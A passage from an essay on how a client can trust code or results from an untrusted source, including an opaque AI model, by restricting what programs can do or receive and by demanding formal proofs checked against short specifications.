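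Restrictions can also help prevent harms that the client forgot to mention in the specification. If the login routine is written in a language that has no command for sending data, the client doesn't have to write "must not email passwords" or think of every other way to send them. The routine can only accept or reject. It could still accept the secret password, but the client can specify precisely which strings it should accept.

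Shortness alone isn't enough, since Meacham hid a leak in 55 lines, and Yee and Wagner's flaw in the voting program Pvote was in a 100-line section. For Meacham's task, it would have been better to restrict what the program receives. The client could use a few lines of their own code to replace every number inside the rectangle with a single zero, then give the image to the program to do the rest. The program couldn't leak the covered text because it would never receive it. The client would have to be sure only of their own few lines, however long and obscure the rest of the code was.

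These methods limit what the client can get. A browser needs far more code than one person can read, and many useful programs have to send data. The limits are tightest for AI models. An inspector can follow every path through a decision tree that approves or rejects loans with a few dozen questions, but such a tree can't write software or answer questions about a contract. Models that can do those things have billions of weights, which nobody can read the way they would read a decision tree.

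A client who rejects everything unclear will also reject good work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who saw one of his favourite problems among those OpenAI claimed to have solved. He found the paper so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the 166-page Navier-Stokes manuscript is also very hard to read, although mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct. An editor who rejected all unclear papers would have rejected this solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

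Formal proofs can reduce this burden, because only the statement of the theorem has to be clear. If a checker accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how long or ugly it is. The same goes for software with a short, readable specification and a long proof that the software meets it. A company could therefore use an AI model that nobody understands, if the company accepts only work that comes with a proof or that its staff can read in full. It could get sorting routines, compilers and theorems this way, but it would need some other reason to trust the model before using it for work such as a medical diagnosis or a business plan.
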